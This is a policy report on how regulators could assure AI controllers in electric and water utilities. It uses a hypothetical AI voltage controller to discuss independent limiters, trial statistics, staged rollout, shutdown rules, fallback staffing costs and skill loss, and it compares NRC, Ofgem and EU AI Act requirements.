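A limiter helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on such shared failures since 1993. If a software fault could disable every copy of a safety system at once, the plant needs a backup that the same fault is unlikely to affect. The backup can do the same job or a different one that protects the plant equally well. In 2023 the NRC began letting plants use risk estimates when deciding how much of this protection they need. Its staff can also accept that a device is free of such faults if the device is simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and internal states.

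For the voltage controller, this means the limiter should not use AI, share code with the AI or rely on the same sensors. If they shared a sensor that read 3 volts too high, the AI would lower the voltage to correct a problem that didn't exist, and the limiter, using the same reading, would not block the change.

The NRC also has a rule, 10 CFR 50.59, that could help with model updates. It lets a nuclear plant change its equipment or procedures without permission unless the change affects the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. For example, the plant must apply for a licence amendment if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a safety equipment malfunction, or could cause a malfunction with a different result from any that the plant has analysed. The plant writes down its reasoning, keeps it for inspectors and sends the NRC a summary at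 least every two years. The criteria date from 1999, but a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026, so the current wording may differ.

A commission could write a similar rule for AI. The company could replace its model without approval as long as the limiter stayed the same and the new model passed the same tests. It would need approval to widen the limits or let the AI control other equipment. This would avoid a months-long review of every update while still letting the commission decide on the changes that matter most.

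One of the NRC's criteria would be hard to apply, though, because the company can't show that a new model is no more likely to malfunction if nobody can estimate how likely the old one was to do so. It would instead have to argue that the limiter contains the new model's mistakes as well as it contained the old one's. The rule also depends on the company judging its own changes honestly, which is why the written records are important.

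The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has not written rules specifically for AI. It reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI but needed clarifying in places. *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the page's term for AI) describes a more recent project with French and German nuclear safety bodies. They are developing ways for regulators to use AI to analyse text such as plant incident reports. This could help inspectors, but it doesn't cover how a utility would justify an AI controller.

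### What a trial can prove

Before the AI controls anything, the company can test it on live data. The AI chooses tap positions, but the tap changers don't act on its choices. Software then calculates how each choice would have affected customers' voltage. A choice counts as a failure if it would have left any customer's voltage outside the permitted range.

Suppose that the AI makes n choices without a failure. If each choice has the same chance p of failing, and the choices are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is:

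(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. If p were any higher, a trial with no failures would be too lucky to be believable. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure. The AI makes 288 decisions a day on one feeder, so this takes 104 days. If the AI fails once, the company needs about 47,400 decisions in total, or 165 days, to support the same claim.

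The British test projects included a much easier target. An AI that inspects X-ray images of welds should have a 90% chance of finding a serious defect, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's existing standard. To show this, by the same reasoning, it would have to find 29 defects in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. Even that many defects can be difficult to collect for a test, because good welders leave few.

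Each feeder needs about 105,000 choices a year, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the AI would make about 10 dangerous choices per feeder per year, or about 1,050 across the company. If the limiter missed 1 in 1,000 of these, and its failures were independent of the AI's, about one a year would reach customers. The limiter makes a bigger difference to safety than any trial the company could realistically run on the AI.

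### Why the calculation is too optimistic

The formula is valid only if the choices are independent, but a choice at 2:00 p.m. is nearly the same as the one at 2:05. The company could even count all 100 feeders and reach 30,000 choices in 25 hours, but those choices would cover only about one day's weather, which is too little to accept as proof.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective number of trials. If the choices come in groups of m, and the correlation within each group is ρ, the effective number is roughly:

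n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each day's 288 choices have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 choices provide only as much evidence as about 1,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 340. In the worst case, all the choices on a given day succeed or fail together. The company then has only 104 independent trials and can conclude only that the AI fails on less than about 3% of days, which could still mean 10 days a year.

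A trial can also miss failures that happen only during storms. Suppose the area has five days of severe storms a year, when trees bring down lines and crews reroute power. If the AI fails on 1 in 50 choices on those days and never fails otherwise, it will make about 29 dangerous choices per feeder per year, an overall rate of about 1 in 3,650. But if storms fall at random through the year, a 104-day trial has about a one in four chance of missing them all. The company would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and nearly all the failures would come when its staff were busiest.

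The company would need 104 storm days, which would take almost 21 years, to prove the 1 in 10,000 rate for storms alone. It can replay old storms instead, but the records only show how the feeders behaved under the old controls, so it would need a computer model to estimate how the feeders would have responded to the AI. Such models are often least accurate when equipment is damaged.

Model updates are a problem even in good weather because, strictly, each new model starts with no trial evidence. A vendor that released a new version every three months would replace each one about two weeks before its 104-day trial ended. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says that AI that keeps learning while in use is probably infeasible to justify in most cases, because the operator would have to show that every possible change was safe. The company should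 therefore freeze the model and treat any retraining as a change to the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does not expect operators to repeat every test after every change, but operators need a method for deciding which tests to repeat.

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure. If its software detects only half of the dangerous choices, the upper bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. A silent trial also can't show how the AI responds to the results of its own actions. In live use, a step up changes the next reading, which might prompt a step down, and so on. This repeated switching could wear out a tap changer even if the silent trial recorded no failures.

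These problems explain how a company could calculate a failure rate even though three nuclear regulators say no method exists for doing so. The calculation is valid for conditions like those in the trial, while the regulators are worried about all other conditions.

### Letting the AI take control gradually

The company can reduce these uncertainties by giving the AI a little control at a time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation supports using early operation to learn about AI, provided that it can fail safely. It expects operators to begin with strict controls and relax them only where experience shows that they are unnecessary. The voltage controller's release might look like this:

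| Stage | What the AI does | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Chooses settings for past days, including every recorded storm | Engineers can explain each dangerous choice and show that the limiter would have contained it |
| Silent trial | Reads live data for at least 104 days, including some storm days, but controls nothing | No dangerous choices, or a longer trial that supports the same bound |
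| One feeder | Takes control on weekdays, with an engineer watching | Voltage stays in range and the tap changer does not keep moving back and forth |
| Ten feeders | Takes control at all hours, in different areas | The limiter blocks no more requests than the company predicted, and staff pass a drill without the AI |
| All 100 feeders | Takes over 15 more feeders a month | The shutdown rule continues to apply |

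The first two stages can't harm customers, and a mistake in the third would affect one neighbourhood. Spreading the ten feeders across different areas also gives the company more varied evidence than it would get from ten feeders hit by the same storm.

The shutdown rule should be specific enough that nobody has to debate it during an emergency. The limiter already disconnects the AI after two minutes of bad voltage. It should also do so if the AI misses two choices in a row, or if the limiter blocks three requests on one feeder in a day. If dangerous requests came independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000, some feeder in the company would reach three in a day by chance about once every seven years, so three in a day probably means the AI has a real fault. If the AI is disconnected on three feeders within an hour, the company should disconnect it on all 100, because they run the same model.

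After a shutdown, the tap changers should return to their local rule instead of staying where the AI left them. A setting that suits a sunny afternoon, when rooftop solar pushes the voltage up, could leave customers with low voltage by evening. Some utility processes have no such backup. If an AI system that doses chlorine at a water plant shuts down, someone may have to take over immediately.

Operators should also be able to disconnect the AI at any time without having to justify it first. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) includes the ability to take manual control among the six things a new tool needs before control room staff will accept it. Before the AI is turned back on, an engineer should explain in writing what went wrong and whether the safety case still holds.

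### Proving how a model will behave

Engineers can sometimes prove how a model will behave over an entire range of inputs, instead of testing a sample of them. Many neural networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero, so a computer can write the whole network as linear equations with a yes-or-no variable for each unit. It can then search for the worst result over the entire range.

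In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2021), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used this method on neural networks that classify a grid's state as safe or unsafe. They could determine the range of conditions that a network would classify as safe, and could find small changes in the data that would make it give the wrong answer. Their test grids had 9, 14 and 162 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

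In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues studied neural networks that choose how much each power plant should produce, on test grids of up to 300 buses. They could not rule out violations of grid limits up to ten times larger than the worst that ordinary sampling found. The worst errors came at the edges of the conditions the networks had trained on, and training on a wider range of conditions made these errors less severe. This is a good reason to distrust a trial in mild weather, since storms are the kind of condition that lies at the edge.

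But their method used simplified equations that ignore differences in voltage, so it could not verify the AI in the example. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis used the full equations in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), on test grids of 14 to 200 buses, but their neural networks predict the state of the grid and do not control it.

Another approach is to build the controller so that it can't behave in certain ways. Shi, Qu and colleagues did this for local voltage in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2022). They allowed the AI to learn only responses that they could prove would stabilise the voltage. In simulations, the controller's penalty score for correcting a disturbance was more than 30% lower than that of a widely used simple controller, and it responded in a third less time. AI controllers without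 the restriction often failed to stabilise the voltage.

This comes closest to the evidence the company needs, and it suggests a safety restriction does not have to make the AI useless. However, the proof is for equipment that adjusts smoothly, while a tap changer moves in steps. It also relies on a simplified model of the feeder, so if the company's records show a line in the wrong place, the proof will not cover the real feeder.

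Verification can therefore replace some of the trial, particularly for rare conditions, but the company would still need the limiter. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) also want people to stay involved and check the results. In closed-loop control, people can't approve 28,800 choices a day, but they could review the records afterwards.

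### Does a safety case make anything safer?

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise that assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Staff at the Nimrod's home base did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

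The engineer Nancy Leveson objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A utility that has already spent $30 million on an AI system would have a strong reason to do this. A vendor could also use a language model to write hundreds of pages of convincing text cheaply. The British guidance now expects operators to disclose where they used AI to write or analyse a safety case, but disclosure doesn't strengthen a weak argument.

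Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who run the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has put his criticisms in an appendix for its inspectors, along with a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly against treating the document itself as the goal.

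The Office for Nuclear Regulation is also trying to cut the paperwork. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guidance as a way to make safety cases practical tools again. The government had asked for simpler safety cases partly to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, so some of the cuts could remove useful checks along with the repetition. The guidance keeps essentially the same standards, and it is too early to tell whether operators will write better cases.

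A commission could make an AI safety case harder to fake by requiring predictions that could prove wrong. The electric company could predict that the limiter will block no more than 90 requests a month across its 100 feeders. If it blocks 200, the case reopens, however well written it is. The commission could also pay someone to look for ways to make the controller fail, and ask a night-shift operator to find the shutdown rule in the document. An operator who doesn't know where the document is would be in the same position as the Nimrod's crews.

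Practice safety cases would also help, since few people have written one for AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project whose participants developed a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The British regulator's seven-month project found no fundamental reason why its two uses of AI could not meet existing rules, but it did not approve either. State commissions could run a similar exercise for an AI voltage controller before a utility asks to use one.

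## Who pays for the ability to run without AI?

The safety case for the voltage controller depends partly on staff who can pass a drill without the AI. Once the AI has run well for a year, they will have little to do on most days, and their salaries will be an obvious place to save money. Shareholders would keep the savings at first, while customers would bear most of the risk.

### What fallback capacity consists of

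To run without AI, a utility can fall back on people, equipment or another program. If it buys the AI from a vendor, it also needs a contract that still protects it if the vendor goes out of business. Any of these can fail at the same time as the AI, sometimes because of it.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail along with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Run the equipment by hand | They are out of practice because the AI has been doing their work |
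| Manual procedures | Tell staff what to operate, and in what order | They describe the plant as it was before the AI, or are stored on the network that has failed |
| Independent protection | Blocks dangerous actions | It relies on the same faulty sensor |
| Simpler backup program | Takes over using fixed rules | It runs on the same servers, or its settings are years out of date |
| Contract that survives the vendor's failure | Lets the utility keep running the software | The AI runs on the vendor's computers, which shut down with the vendor |

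A common precaution against losing a vendor is escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the vendor fails. For AI, the copy would have to include the trained model, and the utility would need servers and engineers to run it. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using licensed software after a bankrupt vendor abandons the contract, but it doesn't require the vendor to keep hosting or updating it.

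The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and foreign agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. It recommends asking vendors whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. It also recommends that operators be able to turn AI features off, and that they set performance thresholds below which a process returns to a system without AI. The advice is voluntary, and a utility that follows it has to find the money to do so.

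### Savings between rate cases

Suppose the hypothetical electric company employs ten people to manage voltage and plan switching, at $200,000 each including benefits. Its commission has just set prices that cover this $2 million a year. The AI then takes over the work, and the next rate case is three years away. If the company cuts all ten posts, it keeps $6 million before tax. Keeping four of them as a fallback reduces that by $2.4 million.

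| | Cuts all ten posts | Keeps four |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' savings before the next rate case | $6.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Yearly staff cost in the new prices | Nothing | $0.8 million |
| Customers' yearly savings under the new prices | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |

At the next rate case, the commission resets prices to match the company's lower costs, which passes the savings to customers. Customers also start to pay for the four remaining posts, which costs a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year about $4. So the fallback staff reduce shareholders' profits only in the first three years, when the AI is newest and the company is most likely to need them.

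The company is then tempted again to cut the four posts. Its prices now include $800,000 a year for them, so it could cut them the day after the rate case and keep another $2.4 million over the next three years. This usually would not break any rule, because a commission approves a total and lets managers decide how to spend it.

A commission could prevent this with a one-way account, which returns to customers any money the company doesn't spend on fallback staff. California's commission has used such accounts for tree trimming near power lines. SB 1011 would have protected the fallback staff's jobs directly. Neither approach would show whether those staff could still do the work.

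The incentive is weaker where prices change more often. Many owners of high-voltage lines charge under FERC-approved formulas that update prices every year, so they keep a saving for a year or two at most. A long multi-year rate plan strengthens the incentive.

Four posts would also barely keep one person on duty at a time, because four people working 40 hours each cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, with nobody to cover holidays. The company might do better to spend the $800,000 on regular practice for engineers and field supervisors who spend most of their time on other work.

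### Does idle backup count as useful?

The used and useful test applies mainly to assets, so a utility can recover the cost of fallback staff as long as the expense is reasonable. Regulators have long accepted that equipment can serve customers by being ready for use. FERC's system of accounts, for example, counts distribution transformers as part of a utility's plant whether they are in service or in reserve. But regulators do object to too much spare capacity. In the 1980s, several commissions refused a full return on new power plants because the utilities had far more capacity than they needed for peak demand and a normal reserve.

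The control program that the AI replaces is a harder case. If the company reports that the AI has taken over, the commission might decide that the old program no longer serves customers and stop allowing a return on it, as Maryland's commission did with BGE's old meters. The company would then have little reason to maintain the program. To avoid this, the commission could state in its order approving the AI that the old program remains in service as a backup, as long as it passes a yearly test.

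Regulators already have several ways to pay for other kinds of backup.

| Backup | How customers pay | How anyone knows it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Spare transformers | Through the rate base, or through fees for a stock that several utilities share | Inspectors can count and test them |
| Reserve generation | Through the rate base, or through payments to plants for being available | Tests, and penalties for plants that don't run in an emergency |
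| Backup control centre | Mostly through transmission charges | NERC requires a yearly test |
| Staff who can work without the AI | As an ordinary operating expense | Usually only if the utility chooses to run a drill |

Paying for readiness isn't enough to ensure it. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, pays power plants through an auction to be available. During a winter storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of its generating capacity failed to run. PJM charged the plants' owners about $1.8 billion in penalties, which a settlement later cut by about a third. A crew that last worked without the AI two years ago can also be less ready than promised.

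Backup control centres have a legal advantage because the Federal Power Act requires FERC to let companies recover the prudent cost of complying with reliability standards. If NERC required companies to keep staff who could run the high-voltage grid without AI, the companies would have a strong claim to recover the cost. No similar rule covers local power lines or water plants, where a utility would have to persuade its own commission or board to approve the cost.

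### Can people still take over?

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because automation has done much of their routine work for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without various kinds of automation. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

Their hand control had held up fairly well. On the way to the airport, they missed 15% of their speed targets when flying fully by hand, compared with 8% on autopilot, and strayed from the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities.

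They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the navigation errors the researchers recorded.

The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the system that would have warned them about it. All 16 said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, possibly because airline training tends to repeat a few familiar failures.

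Casner and colleagues tested a small group of volunteers and had no earlier scores for comparison, so the study can't prove that automation caused the errors. The pattern still matters for utilities, because closing a breaker is like moving the aircraft's controls, while knowing which breaker is safe to close is more like navigation. A drill in which a supervisor calls out each step would test only the manual skill, which people tend to keep.

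Attention may be part of the problem. When asked what they were thinking about, pilots gave answers unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. A control room operator who watches an AI all day could lose track of the grid even while looking at the screens.

Recent practice seems to help. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, and recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. Some regulators already require practice. To stay active, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

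The best-known recent evidence on AI and skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they started using it to 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance did not fall significantly. The study is a reason to measure staff skill at utilities, but it is weak evidence of how much skill those staff would lose.

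Research on control rooms is also divided. A review of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. The review included no studies of real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this effect with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment hadn't properly tested the effect.

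Better displays might help people follow what automation is doing, but possibly not where they need it most. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits when displays revealed the activity of automation that controlled individual components. The result could not be repeated for automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent would do.

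### Why better AI can mean weaker backup

A utility has less reason to pay for staff practice if its AI rarely fails, even if it would bear the full cost of a failure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of an organisation whose staff and software both look for errors. The organisation pays for all the harm from errors it misses, and chooses the amount of staff practice that minimises its total expected cost.

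| Quality of the software | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Highest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace. The result also depends on staff and software finding some of the same errors, which makes human skill less valuable as the software improves. Staff in the model recover with retraining, and the gap between best and worst shrinks to about 6 percentage points after ten periods without the software, but a utility might not have that long.

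The model suggests that making shareholders pay for every AI failure wouldn't be enough to preserve manual skills, so a commission that wants staff to be able to take over would have to set a minimum standard for those skills. In the model, requiring staff to find at least half of all errors without the software adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best software and nothing for the other two organisations.

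Staff can also make up for some lost skill by being more cautious. If the organisation with the best software accepts false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, its staff find 50.6% of errors when the software fails. For a utility, this caution might mean postponing planned maintenance and non-urgent switching.

### The return to manual switching in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, and the hackers used the companies' own remote control systems to open circuit breakers.

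The attackers then tried to stop the companies from recovering. They erased files that the control computers needed, ruined communication devices at substations and scheduled some servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) adds that they flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

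Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The companies were still running with limited controls when American investigators published their account two months later. They therefore needed people who could work this way for weeks.

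The attack involved no AI, but it shows several kinds of fallback failing together. A second control program on the same network might have been erased with the first. The crews succeeded because they knew where to go and the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as E&E News reported in July 2016. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

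The task was also relatively simple. A breaker stays closed once someone closes it, and a local grid can usually keep supplying power for a while without central control. A chlorine pump that needs adjusting every few minutes would be much harder to run by hand for weeks.

### When a second automatic system is better

The attack led some American officials and executives to call for more manual backup, but others had doubts. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility in one small region than for one spread across several states. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called pursuing manual control at the expense of computer security "a step backward".

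People are also too slow for some jobs, such as making the voltage AI's 28,800 choices a day, for which the tap changers' local rule is a better immediate fallback. Operating equipment by hand in a storm can also endanger crews. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if a second automatic check gives enough protection.

A second system can also be cheaper. Suppose one costs $3 million, lasts ten years and needs $150,000 of upkeep a year. With the 7% return used earlier, customers would pay about $5.7 million over the ten years, compared with $8 million for the four posts. The company would also earn $165,000 above its cost of capital on the system, while it would earn nothing on the staff.

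That gives the company a reason to recommend the second system even when it is the worse choice. If the system cost $6 million, customers would pay $9.8 million, more than they would pay for the staff, while the company's gain would double to $330,000. A commission should therefore ask for evidence that the second system would keep working through the failures that matter, including a cyberattack.

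For many utilities, it makes sense to use simple automation for the first minutes without AI, and people for anything that lasts longer or that the designers didn't expect. The number of people needed then depends on how long the automation can work without them, which the utility can test.

### What drills could show

In a useful drill, the company would switch off the AI for a whole shift, without warning, and rely on whoever was on duty. It could do this in a simulator first and then on a small part of the real system. It could add a false sensor reading, because the pilots did badly when their instruments misled them. It could also block the phones and remote controls for an hour, as the hackers did in Ukraine. The company would record how long the crew took to regain control, what mistakes they made and how many customers lost proper service. It could then run the same events with the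 second automatic system to see which fallback worked better.

A few planted errors a year would reveal very little about each operator. If an operator finds five out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. With 50 out of 100, the range is still about 40% to 60%. A company could combine everyone's results to get a clearer estimate for the crew as a whole. Gan and Gan recommend counting false alarms as well, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

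Staff also need to score above the minimum, because retraining takes time to work and would come too late if it began after the AI failed. If they lose 10% of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to help, they need to start about 37% above the required level to stay above it until then.

Practicing on the real system also costs money. If the voltage AI saves $4 million of energy a year, switching it off for 12 days costs about $130,000. Customers would usually pay this, since most utilities pass fuel and power costs on to bills. That comes to about 66 cents a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

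## What do British and European regulators require?

Britain and the European Union have both set out what they expect of utilities that use AI, in more detail than any American utility regulator, but neither makes utilities practise running without it. Britain's energy regulator has issued guidance, which companies do not have to follow. The EU has a binding law, although the duties that matter most for utilities do not start until December 2027.

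### Ofgem's guidance

The British regulator Ofgem published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) in May 2025 and replaced it a year later with *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026). The guidance covers gas and electricity but not water, and addresses everyone involved with AI in the sector, including licensed companies, software developers and consumer groups. Ofgem's licences don't bind software developers, so for them the guidance is only advice.

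Ofgem believes AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", so it pays as much attention to the people and equipment around the AI as to the AI itself. In larger companies, it expects the board or senior managers to set the strategy, with independent challenge, clear responsibility for each risk and control over changes. A company can't pass its responsibility to a vendor. It should be able to find out from the vendor how the AI can fail, and the contract should settle who is liable.

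Ofgem advises companies to compare AI with older technology before choosing it. They should then work out how the AI could fail and make sure the rest of the system can contain the failure. Ofgem mentions the loss of staff skills as one consequence to consider, and asks for arrangements to recover when the AI fails. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing fallback capacity, but it sets no minimum staffing level or time limit and requires no drills.

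Ofgem recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and warns that people may trust the AI too much or too little. Where AI controls equipment, the company should consider the risk that a failure will spread, training that helps operators notice a malfunction and step in, and guardrails that keep the system in a safe state. The limiter in the voltage example would be one such guardrail. The guidance does not require a person to approve each action, so it does not rule out closed-loop AI.

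Companies should do all this in proportion to the risk, which they mostly judge for themselves. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very hard when the technology changes quickly. The first version of California's SB 1011, with its approval step for earthquake valves, supports that argument. Under this approach, though, a company can't be sure how much evidence is enough, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that a company had too little.

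### How the guidance connects to binding rules

Companies need a licence to run a gas or electricity network and must meet its conditions, which include treating customers fairly and, for suppliers, having the capability to operate properly. If AI causes a company to break a condition, Ofgem will not accept the AI as an excuse or a reason for leniency. It can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate customers.

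The hypothetical electric company could be fined at most $30 million, ten times what it could lose if an American commission disallowed the cost of its AI forecasting service. But even if the company were certain to be fined that much after every serious failure, the monitoring in the earlier example on outage penalties would still cost it more than it saved.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply before anything goes wrong, requiring operators of essential services, such as large electricity networks, to manage security risks to the computer systems their service relies on. Ofgem can inspect an operator or make it appoint an approved inspector, so it can in effect order an audit. But the regulations have much the same limit as NERC's CIP-010. They clearly cover a model that hackers have altered, but it is doubtful that they cover a genuine update that makes the model's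 advice worse.

### What Ofgem added in 2026

The second edition of Ofgem's guidance mainly strengthens the advice on transparency. Companies should record the basis of AI decisions and let users challenge those that look wrong. Ofgem was responding largely to AI in customer service and pricing, but such records would also help after an accident in a control room.

Ofgem also runs an AI Reg Lab, where companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with a panel of experts. The lab has been permanent since October 2025 and holds a session every four months. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026) reports on discussions that included critical infrastructure, and notes that taking part does not imply authorisation. The next findings, *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), favour a "human-led, AI-assisted decision environment", which suits advisory AI better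 than closed-loop control.

In June 2026, Ofgem decided to run a 12-month pilot of a test environment, or "sandbox", for AI. According to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), companies will test AI on representative data, separately from live systems. Ofgem aimed to start in late autumn 2026 and to publish the lessons by the end of 2027. Some of the 32 organisations that responded to its consultation wanted stricter requirements for AI that affects critical infrastructure. Energy UK (2026), a trade association, thought the list of aims was too broad to show what the sandbox would focus on, and asked for a narrower list.

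The sandbox could test a control room AI in a simulated storm before operators relied on it. But a good result doesn't count as approval, and the sandbox's design doesn't stop a company from deploying an AI that did badly or was never entered. The sandbox may be more useful for teaching Ofgem what good evidence looks like. Between June and August, Ofgem also asked the industry whether current methods of checking AI are sufficient or whether Ofgem should write more guidance, according to its *AI assurance in the energy sector*.

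### When the EU's AI Act covers a utility

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act's definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a utility uses only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

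The voltage controller shows how hard this can be to apply. Wrong voltages can overheat motors, so its failure could endanger people or property, though its vendor would probably describe it as an energy-saving product. The company could reply that the limiter would prevent the harm, so the AI's failure would endanger nobody. If a regulator accepted this, the high-risk duties would apply to neither the AI nor the limiter, which contains no AI. The act would have encouraged a safer design without requiring anyone to show that the limiter was good enough.

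The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports. The amendments became law two months later, so the final guidelines may differ. The table lists some examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

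| What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Measures pressure in a drinking water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Other safety systems work independently |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect problems but not intervene |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns a control room about a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
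| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions on stability or shutdowns | Yes | None |
| Detects grid anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information for a decision |

The last two examples are very hard to tell apart. Both could describe an AI that flags a strange reading to an operator who is deciding whether to shut down a line.

A missing warning can cause an outage if operators have come to rely on the warning system, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. The European Commission's reasoning is also incomplete, because it considers only false warnings, which don't cause outages.

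### Duties on providers and utilities

Under the act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. A utility that builds AI for its own use is both. The main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems are as follows.

| Subject | Provider | Utility as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it before release | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |
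| Data | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing | Supply relevant input data, where it controls them |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| People | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to step in, and tell workers about the system |
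| Performance | State how accurate the system is, and protect it against errors and attacks | No separate duty |
| Changes | Assess the system again after a substantial modification | Take over the provider's duties if it makes such a change itself |
| Accidents | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

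The rule on changes handles retraining better than CIP-010 does. For a system that keeps learning in use, a provider can describe future changes in its original assessment, and those changes don't trigger a new assessment. This resembles the American nuclear rule on plant changes. It would let a provider retrain a model every month within limits it had already tested. But a provider might describe the planned changes so broadly that almost anything would fit.

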